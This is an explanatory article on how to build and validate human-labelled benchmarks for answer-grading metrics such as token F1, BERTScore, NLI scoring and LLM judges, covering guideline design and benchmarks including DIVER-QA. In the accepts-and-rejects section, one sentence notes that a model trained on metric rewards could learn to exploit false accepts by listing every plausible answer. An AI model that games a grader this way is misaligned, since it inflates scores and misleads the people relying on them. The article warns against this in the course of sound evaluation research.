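# How to build and validate a human-labelled benchmark for metrics that grade language-model answers

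## What does it mean to test a grading metric against people?

Researchers often measure what a language model knows by asking it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. When there are thousands of questions, they usually use a grading metric, an automatic procedure that scores each answer or marks it correct or incorrect. Some metrics compare strings and others are themselves language models, but all of them make mistakes. To find out how many mistakes a metric makes and of what kind, researchers ask people to grade a sample of answers, then compare the metric's grades with the human ones. This comparison is called meta-evaluation, and the graded sample is a human-labelled benchmark for metrics.

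*Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) gives an example of such a mistake. The question is "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?", and the stored answer is "yes". Mistral-7B, a small open language model, replied that Derrickson is an American director and Wood was an American filmmaker, and ended with "Both are of the same nationality." Any reader would accept that answer, but a program that looks for the string "yes" rejects it because the reply doesn't contain that word.

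A benchmark for metrics consists of many rows like this one, each with four entries: the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and the human label. The reference answer is the one that the question set stores as correct (here "yes"). The candidate answer is the one a model gave, and that model is called the candidate model. The human label is the final human verdict on the candidate answer, after votes or discussion have settled any disagreement. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, formally define the test as a classification task. The metric receives some or all of the first three entries and returns "correct" or "incorrect", which should match the human label. Because the candidate answers are fixed text, anyone who invents a new metric can test it on the same rows without collecting new answers or labels.

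Testing a metric against people matters because others draw conclusions from its grades. These grades are used most visibly in benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues found that exact string matching gave one question-answering system a score of 59.2%, while people gave it 68.9%. A reader who saw only the lower figure could not have noticed the discrepancy. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, uses a language model to grade answers, and people labelled 3,313 list elements to check that model's grading. Grades are also used in training. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes reward models among the roles that language models fill as judges. A reward model's scores determine which outputs training makes more likely, so training reinforces whatever the model wrongly accepts.

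### How the metrics work

Exact match accepts a candidate answer only if it is identical to a reference answer after some cleaning. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used it for *SQuAD*, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and ignored punctuation and articles. A strict comparison made sense there because every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. It makes much less sense for a language model that replies in full sentences, so Wang and colleagues used a looser variant that accepts any candidate answer containing a reference answer.

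Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (A token is a word or a piece of one; whole words will do here.) Let $m$ be the number of words that the two answers have in common. Precision $P$ is $m$ divided by the length of the candidate answer, recall $R$ is $m$ divided by the length of the reference answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

When a question has several reference answers, the candidate answer gets its highest score against any of them. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of scoring against a single reference. In the first, the reference is "secondary school teachers" and the candidate is "secondary school". Two words match, so $P = 2/2$, $R = 2/3$ and $F_1 = 0.8$. In the second, the reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain", which scores 0.67 although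 it leaves out the important word, "infrequent".

The formula also explains why long answers do so badly. Suppose Mistral-7B had put "Yes" in front of its reply. The reply would then have 17 words, not counting articles, one of which matches, so $F_1$ would be 2/18, or about 0.11. In general, if a candidate answer of $n$ words contains the whole of a reference answer of $r$ words, its $F_1$ is $2r/(n+r)$, which is below 0.5 when $n$ is more than three times $r$. Any reply of four words or more therefore scores below 0.5 against a one-word reference answer.

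ROUGE-L is computed the same way, except that $m$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. "Wood, Ed" has a token F1 of 1 against "Ed Wood", but a ROUGE-L score of only 0.5 if precision and recall count equally. ROUGE-L still has the length problem. Recent papers still use these metrics. *LitSeg* (2026), on splitting literary texts for retrieval, uses all three. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026), on compressing a model's working memory, grades question answering by token F1 and summaries by ROUGE-L.

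*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. It uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. It then matches each token in either text to the most similar token in the other, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average similarity over the reference answer's tokens is recall, the average over the candidate answer's tokens is precision, and the two combine as in token F1. "Consumers prefer imported cars" can therefore score well against "people like foreign cars", even though they share only one word.

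BLEURT uses the same kind of model but learns to score from human ratings. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, first trained BERT on about 6.5 million pairs made by altering Wikipedia sentences (masking words and refilling the gaps, translating to another language and back, dropping words). They then trained it further on human ratings, mostly of machine translations, to predict the rating a person would give. These ratings concern sentence quality, which is not quite the same as the correctness of a factual answer.

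BEM, short for BERT matching, is a classifier that takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the candidate is at least as good as the reference. Bulian and colleagues collected human judgments on whether one answer to a *SQuAD* question could replace another, and trained BERT on 9,090 of them.

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of classifying whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Its use in question answering goes back at least to 2006, and *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (2021) revived it with neural models. Balamurali and Cheng apply it to grading. They give an off-the-shelf NLI model two texts, the question with the candidate answer and the question with the reference answer, and use the probability that the first entails the second as the score. In principle, extra detail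 in a long reply does not lower the score, because a text still entails its own parts. A vague answer should score lower, because "17th century" does not entail "1689". Their second version, NLI+lex, adds a flag for whether the reference answer appears word for word in the candidate answer.

Finally, an LLM judge is a language model with a grading prompt. In the standard protocol, described in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and the model returns a verdict on whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. Gu and colleagues also describe prompts for giving numerical scores, comparing two answers and choosing among several options, but a yes/no verdict is the natural form when there is a reference answer. The prompt can include detailed rules. For example, under the prompt that *Why Don't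 You Know?* (2026) uses for questions with several correct answers, a reply is incorrect if any item in it is outside the correct set.

Judges also differ in how they reach a verdict. Balamurali and Cheng had theirs output only 1 or 0. Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024), in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, had smaller open models write an explanation first, sampled three responses and took the majority verdict. In one difficult example, the question is who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived, the reference answer is "Uninhabited", and the candidate answer is "Virginia Algonquians". Two of the three responses accepted the candidate, and one rejected it for contradicting the reference. Their prompt permits the model to use its own knowledge, so the majority verdict was allowed. Under the protocol in *Judging Against the Reference*, the same verdict would count as an error.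 Whether it is an error depends on what the human labellers were meant to decide.

| Metric | What it computes | Is the question part of the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Identity after cleaning | No |
| Token F1 | Share of common words | No |
| ROUGE-L | Longest common word sequence | No |
| BERTScore | Similarity of token vectors | Not in its standard form |
| BLEURT | Predicted human rating | No |
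| BEM | Probability that the candidate can replace the reference | Yes |
| NLI scoring | Probability that the candidate entails the reference | Yes, as Balamurali and Cheng use it |
| LLM judge | A generated verdict | Yes |

The last column matters because a metric can need the question to judge an answer. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" only because the question was what types of teachers were retiring the most. Nobody could tell whether the Derrickson answer, "Both are of the same nationality", means "yes" without knowing the question. How much the question helps varies with the material. When Bulian and colleagues trained their classifier on the two answers alone, it agreed with people on 89.3% of one model's *SQuAD* answers, and adding the question raised this only to 90.7%. But those answers are short phrases from a passage, and comparing the two strings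 is often enough. Balamurali and Cheng, whose candidate answers are longer and more varied, regard the missing question as a critical reason why BERTScore, BLEURT and the word-overlap metrics trail the better ones.

Sometimes the question can be added to the text given to a metric that has no separate input for it. Wang and colleagues put the question in front of both answers before computing BERTScore. This gives the vectors some context, but it also tends to raise every score because both texts now share the question's words.

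Six of the eight metrics in the table, all but exact match and the LLM judge, return a graded score, while the human label is yes or no. Comparing the two requires a cutoff, so the result depends on the cutoff as well as the metric. Both Wang and colleagues and Balamurali and Cheng chose 0.5, which is reasonable for a probability but fairly arbitrary for a cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues observed that raw BERTScore values occupy only a limited part of their possible range, and they offer a rescaled version that is easier to read.

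### Accepts and rejects

Once every metric returns a verdict, there are four possible combinations of verdict and human label. For example, suppose the question is which city hosted the 1896 Summer Olympics, the reference answer is "Athens", and there are ten invented candidate answers. The metric is the looser kind of string matching, which accepts any answer that contains "Athens".

| Candidate answer | Human label | Metric |
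|---|---|---|
| Athens | correct | accepts |
| It was Athens, Greece. | correct | accepts |
| Athens hosted them in April 1896. | correct | accepts |
| The host city was Athens. | correct | accepts |
| They were held in Athens, not in Paris. | correct | accepts |
| The Greek capital | correct | rejects |
| Athina, as the Greeks call it | correct | rejects |
| Paris | incorrect | rejects |
| I believe it was London. | incorrect | rejects |
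| Paris, after Athens withdrew | incorrect | accepts |

Counting the rows gives a table with four cells:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Metric accepts | 5 true accepts | 1 false accept |
| Metric rejects | 2 false rejects | 2 true rejects |

In statistics these are the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and nearly every number in a meta-evaluation is calculated from them. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the metric accepts, here 5 out of 7, or 0.71. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Prevalence is the share of candidate answers that people labelled correct, here 7 out of 10, or 0.70. Prevalence describes the sample of answers, not the metric, but it strongly affects how good the metric looks.

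The metric and people give the same verdict on 7 of the 10 answers. A metric that accepts everything would also agree with people on 7 of the 10, because 7 of the answers are correct. The agreement rate therefore doesn't distinguish the two metrics, but sensitivity and specificity do, since the metric that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The first metric's specificity is fragile, however, because it is based on only three incorrect answers, and one more false accept would halve it. Any benchmark with few incorrect answers has this weakness, regardless of its total size.

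Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel out in the overall score. The metric accepts six answers in all, so it would give the candidate model a score of 60%, compared with 70% from people. The scores differ by only one answer, but the metric graded three incorrectly. False rejects make a model look worse than it is, and they most affect models that phrase things in their own way. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, false accepts can teach a model to exploit the metric, because a model that listed every plausible host city would satisfy this metric every time.

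### DIVER-QA

Ten answers are enough to define the terms, but a usable benchmark needs many more, from more than one kind of question and more than one model. Balamurali and Cheng built DIVER-QA, short for "diverse question answering", because they found the existing collections of human verdicts too narrow on both counts. They took 120 questions from each of five question sets:

- AdversarialQA, reading-comprehension questions that people wrote to be hard for models
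- *SQuAD*, with its questions about Wikipedia passages
- MedQA, from medical examinations
- HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, as the one about Derrickson and Wood does
- TriviaQA, from quiz competitions

Five models each answered all 600 questions, producing 3,000 candidate answers. The paper's main text names only four of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The fifth, Mixtral-8x7B, appears in the appendix tables on annotator agreement. Mistral-7B, which wrote the opening example, is not one of the five.

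Three people judged each candidate answer, voting "yes" or "no" on whether it matched the reference answer, and the majority verdict became the human label. The 3,000 labels are therefore based on 9,000 verdicts, 1,800 from each of five annotators.

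## What exactly should annotators be asked to decide?

Whoever writes the guideline has to choose whether annotators judge an answer's match to the reference, its truth or its usefulness, because these often lead to different labels for the same answer. The DIVER-QA annotators voted on whether an answer matched the reference, which is a narrower question than whether it is right. An answer can match a reference that is wrong, and a true answer can differ from the reference or be useless to the person who asked.

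For example, the reference answer to "Which country has the largest population?" might be "China" if it dates from 2020, but India overtook China in 2023.

| Candidate answer | Matches the reference? | True? | Useful to someone asking today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | yes | no | no |
| India | no | yes | yes |
| In 2020 it was China. | yes | yes | no |
| A country in Asia | no | yes | no |

What researchers can claim for a metric depends on which labels they trained or tested it on. High agreement with the matching labels shows that the metric can compare two answers to a question, but not that it can recognise a true answer. Comparing answers is enough if the references are good, and annotators can supply these labels quickly without knowing the subject. Labels for truth would support the claim that the metric recognises true answers, but annotators then have to check facts, as they did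 for Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues in 2023, who showed them no reference and let them search the web. Labels for usefulness support the broadest claim, but they depend on who is asking and why.

Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, a set of questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, collected several of these labels for the same answers. Two annotators judged each answer on four yes/no criteria:

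- correct: right given the reference answer, ignoring minor errors that leave the overall meaning intact
- truthful: true in its entirety, whether or not it answers the question
- relevant: only what the question asks for, at a suitable level of detail
- coherent: grammatical and in the right language

An answer met a criterion only if both annotators said yes. Llama 3.3 70B, the best text model they graded, got 52.5% of the English-language questions about Czechia correct, but only 44.7% of its answers met all four criteria. The choice of criteria changed its score by almost eight points.

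The choice of criteria also changed how good a metric looked. Libovický and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as an LLM judge too, with a prompt that asked only whether the answer was correct. On text questions, its verdicts correlated at 0.79 with the human labels for correctness. The correlation fell to 0.78 when the labels also required truth, to 0.74 when they required relevance as well, and to 0.72 with all four criteria. The verdicts were the same each time. The 0.79 measures agreement on correctness alone, so it isn't evidence that this judge can assess overall answer quality.

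The annotators found relevance, the closest of the four criteria to usefulness, harder to agree on than correctness or truthfulness. Their average kappa was 0.70 for relevance, 0.84 for correctness and 0.86 for truthfulness.

Matching seems the safest choice on these figures, but it relies on the reference answers being correct. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, sampled 200 questions from four reading-comprehension sets, one of them HotpotQA, which also supplied questions for DIVER-QA. They discarded 39 because the reference answer was incorrect. Annotators who judge only the match would reject true answers to such questions and accept false ones. Discarding the questions solves this for the test, but the test then can't show what a metric does when the reference is wrong, which will happen in use. An easy alternative is to keep asking annotators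 about the match and give them a separate box for "the reference is wrong". Users can then filter those rows out or study them.

A single sentence in a guideline can also confuse matching with truth. Ho and colleagues' guideline defines a correct answer as one that "matches the gold answer or is a valid alternative". Their example of a valid alternative is another way of writing a name, which is still a match. But an annotator could take "valid alternative" to mean any other true answer, and accept "India" in the table above.

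### Answer equivalence

Bulian and colleagues worked out what "match" should mean in more detail than anyone else discussed here. They call their relation answer equivalence. Given a question and the passage it is about, a candidate answer is good in place of a reference answer if:

1. it contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains, and
2. it adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

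Despite its name, this relation is asymmetric. One *SQuAD* question is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is "location", and a model answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". The model's answer can replace the reference because it adds relevant detail, but "location" could not replace the longer answer if that were the reference. Token F1 is symmetric by construction, so it is 0.14 in both directions. The asymmetry also matters in practice, since the paper's BEM classifier agreed with people on 89.7% of test examples and a symmetrised version agreed on only 84.6%.

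Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference (as the "first answer") and the candidate (as the "second answer"). They then answered up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the second answer a completely different answer? If yes, the rating ends.
2. Would the second answer give someone asking this question at least the same information, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous? If yes, the rating ends.
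3. Does the second answer remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

The candidate counts as equivalent if the rater answers "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. Questions 3 and 4 only record why a related answer failed.

Question 2 is long because it includes the exact definition. In early rounds, the question was just "Can the second answer be used in place of the first answer?", and the definition was in the general task description. Raters were often confused about the details, and moving the definition into the question worked better. The task also avoided the word "equivalence", since raters might each have understood it differently.

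The raters judged only answers that exact match had rejected. They gave 23,260 ratings on 17,655 examples, of which 9,090 came from models answering *SQuAD* training questions and 8,565 from three models answering its development questions. Raters found 55% of the pairs equivalent. This is a share of pairs rather than of distinct answers, because each development answer was paired with every available reference, up to six, and could be equivalent to one but not another. For the training questions, the share was 69.9%.

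Agreement was high. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.84, and all raters agreed on over 88% of the 2,503 examples that had several ratings. The other examples, 86% of the total, have only one rating each, so alpha indicates how consistently the raters did the task in general but doesn't show whether any particular label is reliable.

A larger limitation is that the answers came from *SQuAD* models, which copy from the passage, so extra detail is usually true. A language model, however, may add a made-up middle name or exact date. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepts these more specific answers. It learned from labels in which extra detail was mostly harmless, and its input doesn't include the information needed to check that detail.

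They also point out that equivalence can depend on the date. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022. They suggest recording when and where each annotation was made.

### Rules for hard cases

Even the long version of question 2 leaves raters to decide what is "important" or "excessive". Language models give longer and more varied answers, so raters face these decisions constantly, and the guidelines need rules for them.

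One way to find the cases that need a rule is to look for answers that an LLM judge grades inconsistently. Haas, Yona and colleagues did this in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), their revision of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had the existing judge grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses with the most inconsistent grades. Four patterns recurred: correct answers with extra information, approximately correct numbers, replies that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find, and soft refusals or hedges.

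The table compares four published sets of rules. The first two are for people, and the other two are prompts for LLM judges: the SimpleQA prompt, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) and *SealQA* (2025) both reuse, and the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). The table includes prompts because a judge and the annotators need the same rules, as in the Jamestown example. A dash means the published wording has no rule for that case.

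| Case | Bulian and colleagues | Libovický and colleagues | SimpleQA prompt | *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the reference is missing | Not equivalent if the part is important | Not relevant if too general | Correct if the question already implies the part | Incorrect unless the answer still implies or covers the reference |
| Extra true detail | Equivalent unless excessive | Correct, not relevant | Correct | Correct |
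| Extra false detail | Not equivalent if misleading | Correct if minor, not truthful | Incorrect | Correct if it belongs to an explanation |
| Right answer with a hedge | – | – | Correct | Correct |
| Refusal | – | Not truthful | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Number near the reference | – | – | Must agree to the last significant figure | – |

**Underspecified answers.** A reference may be more detailed than the question requires. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) marks "December" incorrect if the reference is "December 20". This works if the question asked for the day, but if it asked for the month, the rule rejects a correct answer. Haas and colleagues found and corrected SimpleQA references with dates that were more or less precise than the question called for. It's better to require only as much detail as the question asks for. The SimpleQA prompt does this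 by allowing an answer to omit the word "award" if the question already asks for an award. Raters for Bulian and colleagues similarly accepted "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers", but they rejected "June" for "every June", where the missing word changes the meaning.

**Extra detail.** Most guidelines accept extra detail if it is true, but they disagree about false detail. Suppose a model answers the previous section's question about which city hosted the 1896 Olympics with "Athens, where the Games opened in July". The Games opened in April. This answer is incorrect under the SimpleQA prompt because it contains a false statement. Libovický and colleagues would probably count it as correct but not truthful. It would be correct under the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, where the judge is instructed to ignore explanations. Each rule is defensible for some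 purpose, but annotators can enforce a strict one only if they look up every additional claim, because the reference doesn't include details such as the month. If the guideline forbids false detail but annotators have no time to search, the labels will depend on what they happen to know.

**Hedging.** One example answer in the SimpleQA grading prompt names Barack Obama's children but adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to check. The prompt counts this answer as correct, and it counts a wrong answer with the same hedge as incorrect. Ignoring the hedge makes sense when researchers want to compare how confident a model sounds with how often it is right, because the label must then record only accuracy. If the label is meant to measure usefulness, the hedge matters.

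A list may be one complete answer or a set of guesses, and Ho and colleagues had no rule to separate the two. When asked which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, a model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", while the reference was just "actor". The human label was "incorrect", but the LLM judge Qwen 2.5 72B accepted the answer. In another case the reference listed three professions and the model gave one of them, and again only the judge accepted it. This judge's correlation with human labels was 0.35 for questions about jobs and 0.90 for questions about numbers. There were only 72 answers about jobs, from nine questions, so the exact figure means little. But Ho and colleagues explain convincingly that answers can list more or fewer jobs than the reference, and that it is unclear how to grade them. A usable guideline would specify how many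 parts of the reference an answer needs, and whether a wrong or extra item makes it incorrect.

**Refusals.** With yes/no labels, "I don't know" has to count as incorrect. SimpleQA adds a third label, "not attempted", which can change how models compare. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the other 40 wrong, while the second gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Of the questions they attempted, the first got 60% right and the second 86%. SimpleQA's final score is the harmonic mean of the percentage correct on all questions and the percentage correct on attempted questions, which is 60 for the first model and 71 for the second.

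The boundary of the third grade is also unclear. Haas and colleagues give the example of a question about how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, and the model replied that the show never states the number but that it was a very long time. This could be a refusal or a false claim about the show. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does settle the opposite case, specifying that a random guess counts as an attempt.

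**Units and rounding.** A change of unit should make no difference unless the question specifies one. Bulian and colleagues mention "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m", which are the same range but have a token F1 of 0. Rounding is harder, because it's often unclear how many figures of a round number are significant. Under the SimpleQA prompt, an answer has to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so 115k and 124k are acceptable for 120k, but 113k is not. One SimpleQA reference says that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913. A model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. That is correct if only the 2 in 200 is significant, since 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if all three digits are.

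Haas and colleagues dropped the general rule and wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference. For the longitude of Lilongwe, whose reference is 33.7738, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. This change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, even though numbers are only one of several answer types in the set.

No list of rules will cover every answer. Thakur and colleagues let annotators mark the uncovered ones "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for later review, which is better than forcing them to guess.

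### Are yes/no labels enough?

Balamurali and Cheng write that their metric still has trouble with partially correct answers. DIVER-QA can't measure how much, because its labels don't identify which answers are partially correct. An annotator who sees two of three required items must vote "yes" or "no", so the answer gets the same label as either a fully correct answer or a completely wrong one.

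*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva et al., 2026) uses eight classes instead. The table lists them from best to worst, with invented answers to a question from the paper, "Name three cities in Europe". The reference answer is "Paris, Rome, Madrid". The last column shows the average score for real answers in each class on the paper's own metric, CAP, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Class | Example | Mean CAP score |
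|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid | 98.6 |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain | 86.8 |
| Alternative-correct | Oslo, Vienna, Lisbon | 31.7 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals | 49.9 |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | 78.0 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo | 38.5 |
| Invalid | Lima, Cairo, Tokyo | 14.6 |
| Contradictory | There are no cities in Europe. | 4.2 |

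The eight classes form 28 pairs. The top three classes are tied, which leaves 25 pairs in which one class should score higher than the other. The main test is whether a metric's average scores put the classes in these 25 pairs in the right order.

The benchmark, CAP-Correctness, has 8,827 examples built from three sets of school and university exam questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the candidate answers. For each answer, it received the question, the reference answer, and the definition of a class, and was told, for example, to reproduce only part of the reference. The requested class served as the label. This method gives roughly equal numbers of answers in each class, but a label is correct only if the model followed the instructions.

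To check this, human annotators relabelled 1,638 examples. Their kappa with the machine-made labels was 0.779. It rises to 0.879 when disagreements between distant classes count more than those between neighbours, so most of the disagreements were small. Only one person labelled each example, so there is no estimate of how often two people would choose the same one of the eight classes. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

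CAP itself is an NLI metric. A small model first turns the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Paris and Rome are cities in Europe". An NLI model then compares the reference statement $r$ with the candidate statement $c$ in both directions:

$$\text{CAP} = 0.85\,D(r \to c) + 0.15\,D(c \to r)$$

Here $D$ is the probability of entailment plus 0.3 times the probability of "neutral". CAP was compared on 7,827 test examples with five other metrics, including BERTScore and COMET, a learned metric made for machine translation.

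| | BERTScore | COMET | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class pairs in the wrong order, of 25 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Better answer scores higher, all pairs of answers (%) | 56.2 | 61.1 | 77.7 |
| Overinclusive-valid scores above partial (%) | 32.0 | 26.9 | 16.3 |
| Overinclusive-valid scores above overinclusive-invalid (%) | 30.9 | 41.6 | 69.5 |

Chance is 50% in the last three rows. BERTScore is only slightly better than chance overall, and it is worse than chance at separating true extra detail from false. CAP does much better overall, but it almost always scores an incomplete answer higher than a complete one with true additions.

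This follows from the formula. An ideal NLI model would label the direction from reference to partial answer as entailment, so $D(r \to c) = 1$, and the reverse as neutral, so $D(c \to r) = 0.3$. CAP is then $0.85 + 0.045$, or about 0.90. For a complete answer with true additions, the two values swap and CAP is $0.255 + 0.15$, or about 0.41. A correct alternative such as "Oslo, Vienna, Lisbon" is neutral in both directions and gets 0.30. These figures are close to the averages in the table of classes, so better NLI models alone wouldn't fix the problem. Balamurali and Cheng use only the direction from candidate to reference, which would favour complete answers over partial ones. Yes/no labels would make this difference between the designs hard to see.

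Finer labels are therefore useful for diagnosis, and they took a modest amount of time to produce. Two people spent about 12 hours each producing about 6,000 labels in total, including some for a different task, which is roughly 14 seconds per label. But the answers were short, and a second opinion on each label would have doubled the time.

Some classes may also be too rare to be worth including. Yotkova and colleagues had people label about 3,000 answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B gave to questions from the benchmark. All eight classes occurred, but only 29 answers were overinclusive-invalid and 17 contradictory. The prompt asked for short answers without elaboration, so false additions are probably more common in ordinary use, but a benchmark of natural answers would still need to be very large to support any conclusions about these two classes. By contrast, 579 answers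 were alternative-correct, the class that CAP underrates most.

A more basic objection is that the ordering may be arbitrary, which would make a score for respecting it arbitrary too. The ordering ranks "Paris and Rome" above "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo", but someone compiling a list to check later might prefer the longer answer, while someone who will act on it unchecked might not. Yotkova and colleagues accept that their ordering is a design choice, but argue that such a choice is unavoidable because "there is no taxonomy-free notion of how correct an open-ended answer is". In their view, an explicit ordering at least allows others to inspect it and to test every metric against the same target. They also allow users to reorder neighbouring classes, in particular partial and overinclusive-valid.

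The reply is partly right. A yes/no label hides the same kind of choice, because someone has to decide whether a partial answer counts as correct. But the comparison between metrics still isn't neutral, because CAP's weights were chosen on 1,000 examples labelled with this same ordering, and the other metrics had no such advantage. CAP's lead shows that it follows this ordering better, and a different ordering could shrink the lead.

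The classes are also useful without the ordering. A researcher can merge them into "correct" and "incorrect" in whichever way suits the purpose and check whether a metric's results hold up. Separate yes/no questions serve much the same purpose and give annotators less to learn. The four questions of Bulian and colleagues distinguish answers that fail because something is missing from those that fail because something misleading was added. The four criteria of Libovický and colleagues yield both a lenient and a strict label from the same annotations. For a new benchmark like DIVER-QA, the most sensible design is probably a main question about matching, with the definition written into it, followed by short questions about missing content, false additions and a faulty reference. The extra questions could appear only when they apply, so most answers would still take a single click.

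## Which questions and which models' answers should the benchmark contain?

A metric can do well on one kind of answer and badly on another, so a benchmark's results depend on which answers people label. Ho and colleagues had eight models answer the same 161 questions and tested the judge Qwen 2.5 72B on each model's answers separately. The judge's correlation with the human labels was 0.95 for the answers of Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.72 for those of Mixtral-8x7B.

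### What variety tests

Varying the questions shows whether a metric works beyond one kind of content. Numbers test whether it notices small differences between strings, names test whether it knows aliases, and medical questions test whether it copes with specialist vocabulary. On DIVER-QA's MedQA part, the best metric has an F1 of 0.731, and BERTScore and BLEURT have 0.030. (This F1 has the same formula as token F1, but it is calculated from verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that people labelled correct, and recall is sensitivity.)

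Leaving out a question type because it seems easy is risky. Ho and colleagues excluded yes/no questions, arguing that exact match and token F1 handle them well. But string matching failed on the yes/no question about Derrickson and Wood, which comes from one of Ho and colleagues' four sources.

Answer length matters even more, and it changes with each generation of models. In 2022, Bulian and colleagues tested metrics on short spans that models had copied from a passage. Balamurali and Cheng tested some of the same metrics, with the same cutoff of 0.5, on the longer replies in DIVER-QA.

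| Metric | Agreement with people, short spans | Agreement with people, DIVER-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 76% | 29% |
| BLEURT | 73% | 49% |
| BERTScore | 70% | 49% |
| BEM | 90% | 82% |

The questions and the labelling rules differ too, so length isn't the only cause. For token F1 it is probably the main one, since a long reply scores below 0.5 however good it is. Token F1 was the second-best of these four metrics on the short spans and is the worst on DIVER-QA. Anyone who chose it over BERTScore based on the 2022 figures would have had the worse metric for the next generation of models.

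The same could happen to DIVER-QA, whose five candidate models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may format their answers differently, add more qualifications or make subtler mistakes. Anyone using a metric on a new model should first label a small sample of that model's answers.

The stronger the candidate models, the fewer incorrect answers the benchmark will contain. In Bulian and colleagues' data, people accepted 83% of the *SQuAD* answers from BiDAF, an older system, and 97% of those from the stronger XLNet. A thousand answers would include about 170 incorrect ones from BiDAF but only about 30 from XLNet, which is too few for a good estimate of specificity. Weak models make more errors, but many of them are probably obvious. A benchmark also needs enough of the plausible errors that strong models make, which requires harder questions.

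Every candidate model should answer the same questions, as in DIVER-QA. There, BEM's MCC ranges from 0.49 to 0.62 depending on the candidate model, and NLI+lex's ranges from 0.64 to 0.67. All five models answered the same questions, so differences between questions can't explain BEM's wider range. However, five answers to one question carry less statistical information than answers to five different questions.

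### Rules from quiz competitions

In *PEDANTS* (first circulated as PANDA), Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) had already built a benchmark from several question sets. They took their labelling rules from professional answer judges, using the guidelines of National Academic Quiz Tournaments (a company that runs school and open quiz competitions), the rules of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and a 2020 competition for question-answering systems. To find out which rules mattered for text, they read 200 answers on which BEM and people disagreed, looked for rules that explained the disagreement, and ended up with seven.

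| Rule | Reference answer | Candidate answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known aliases are acceptable | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | correct |
| Numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | incorrect |
| Less detail is acceptable if the essential part is there | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | correct |
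| More detail is acceptable if it contradicts nothing | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | correct |
| The meaning must match, not just the words | A boulder | A rock | incorrect |
| Irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions are incorrect | The capital of France is Paris | Paris is the largest city in France | incorrect |
| Correct answers missing from the reference list are acceptable | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | correct |

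The question in the last row is when the Golden State Warriors won the basketball championship. They did win in 2022, but the reference doesn't show that, so annotators following this rule have to judge whether the answer is true. The other six rules are mostly about whether the answer matches the reference.

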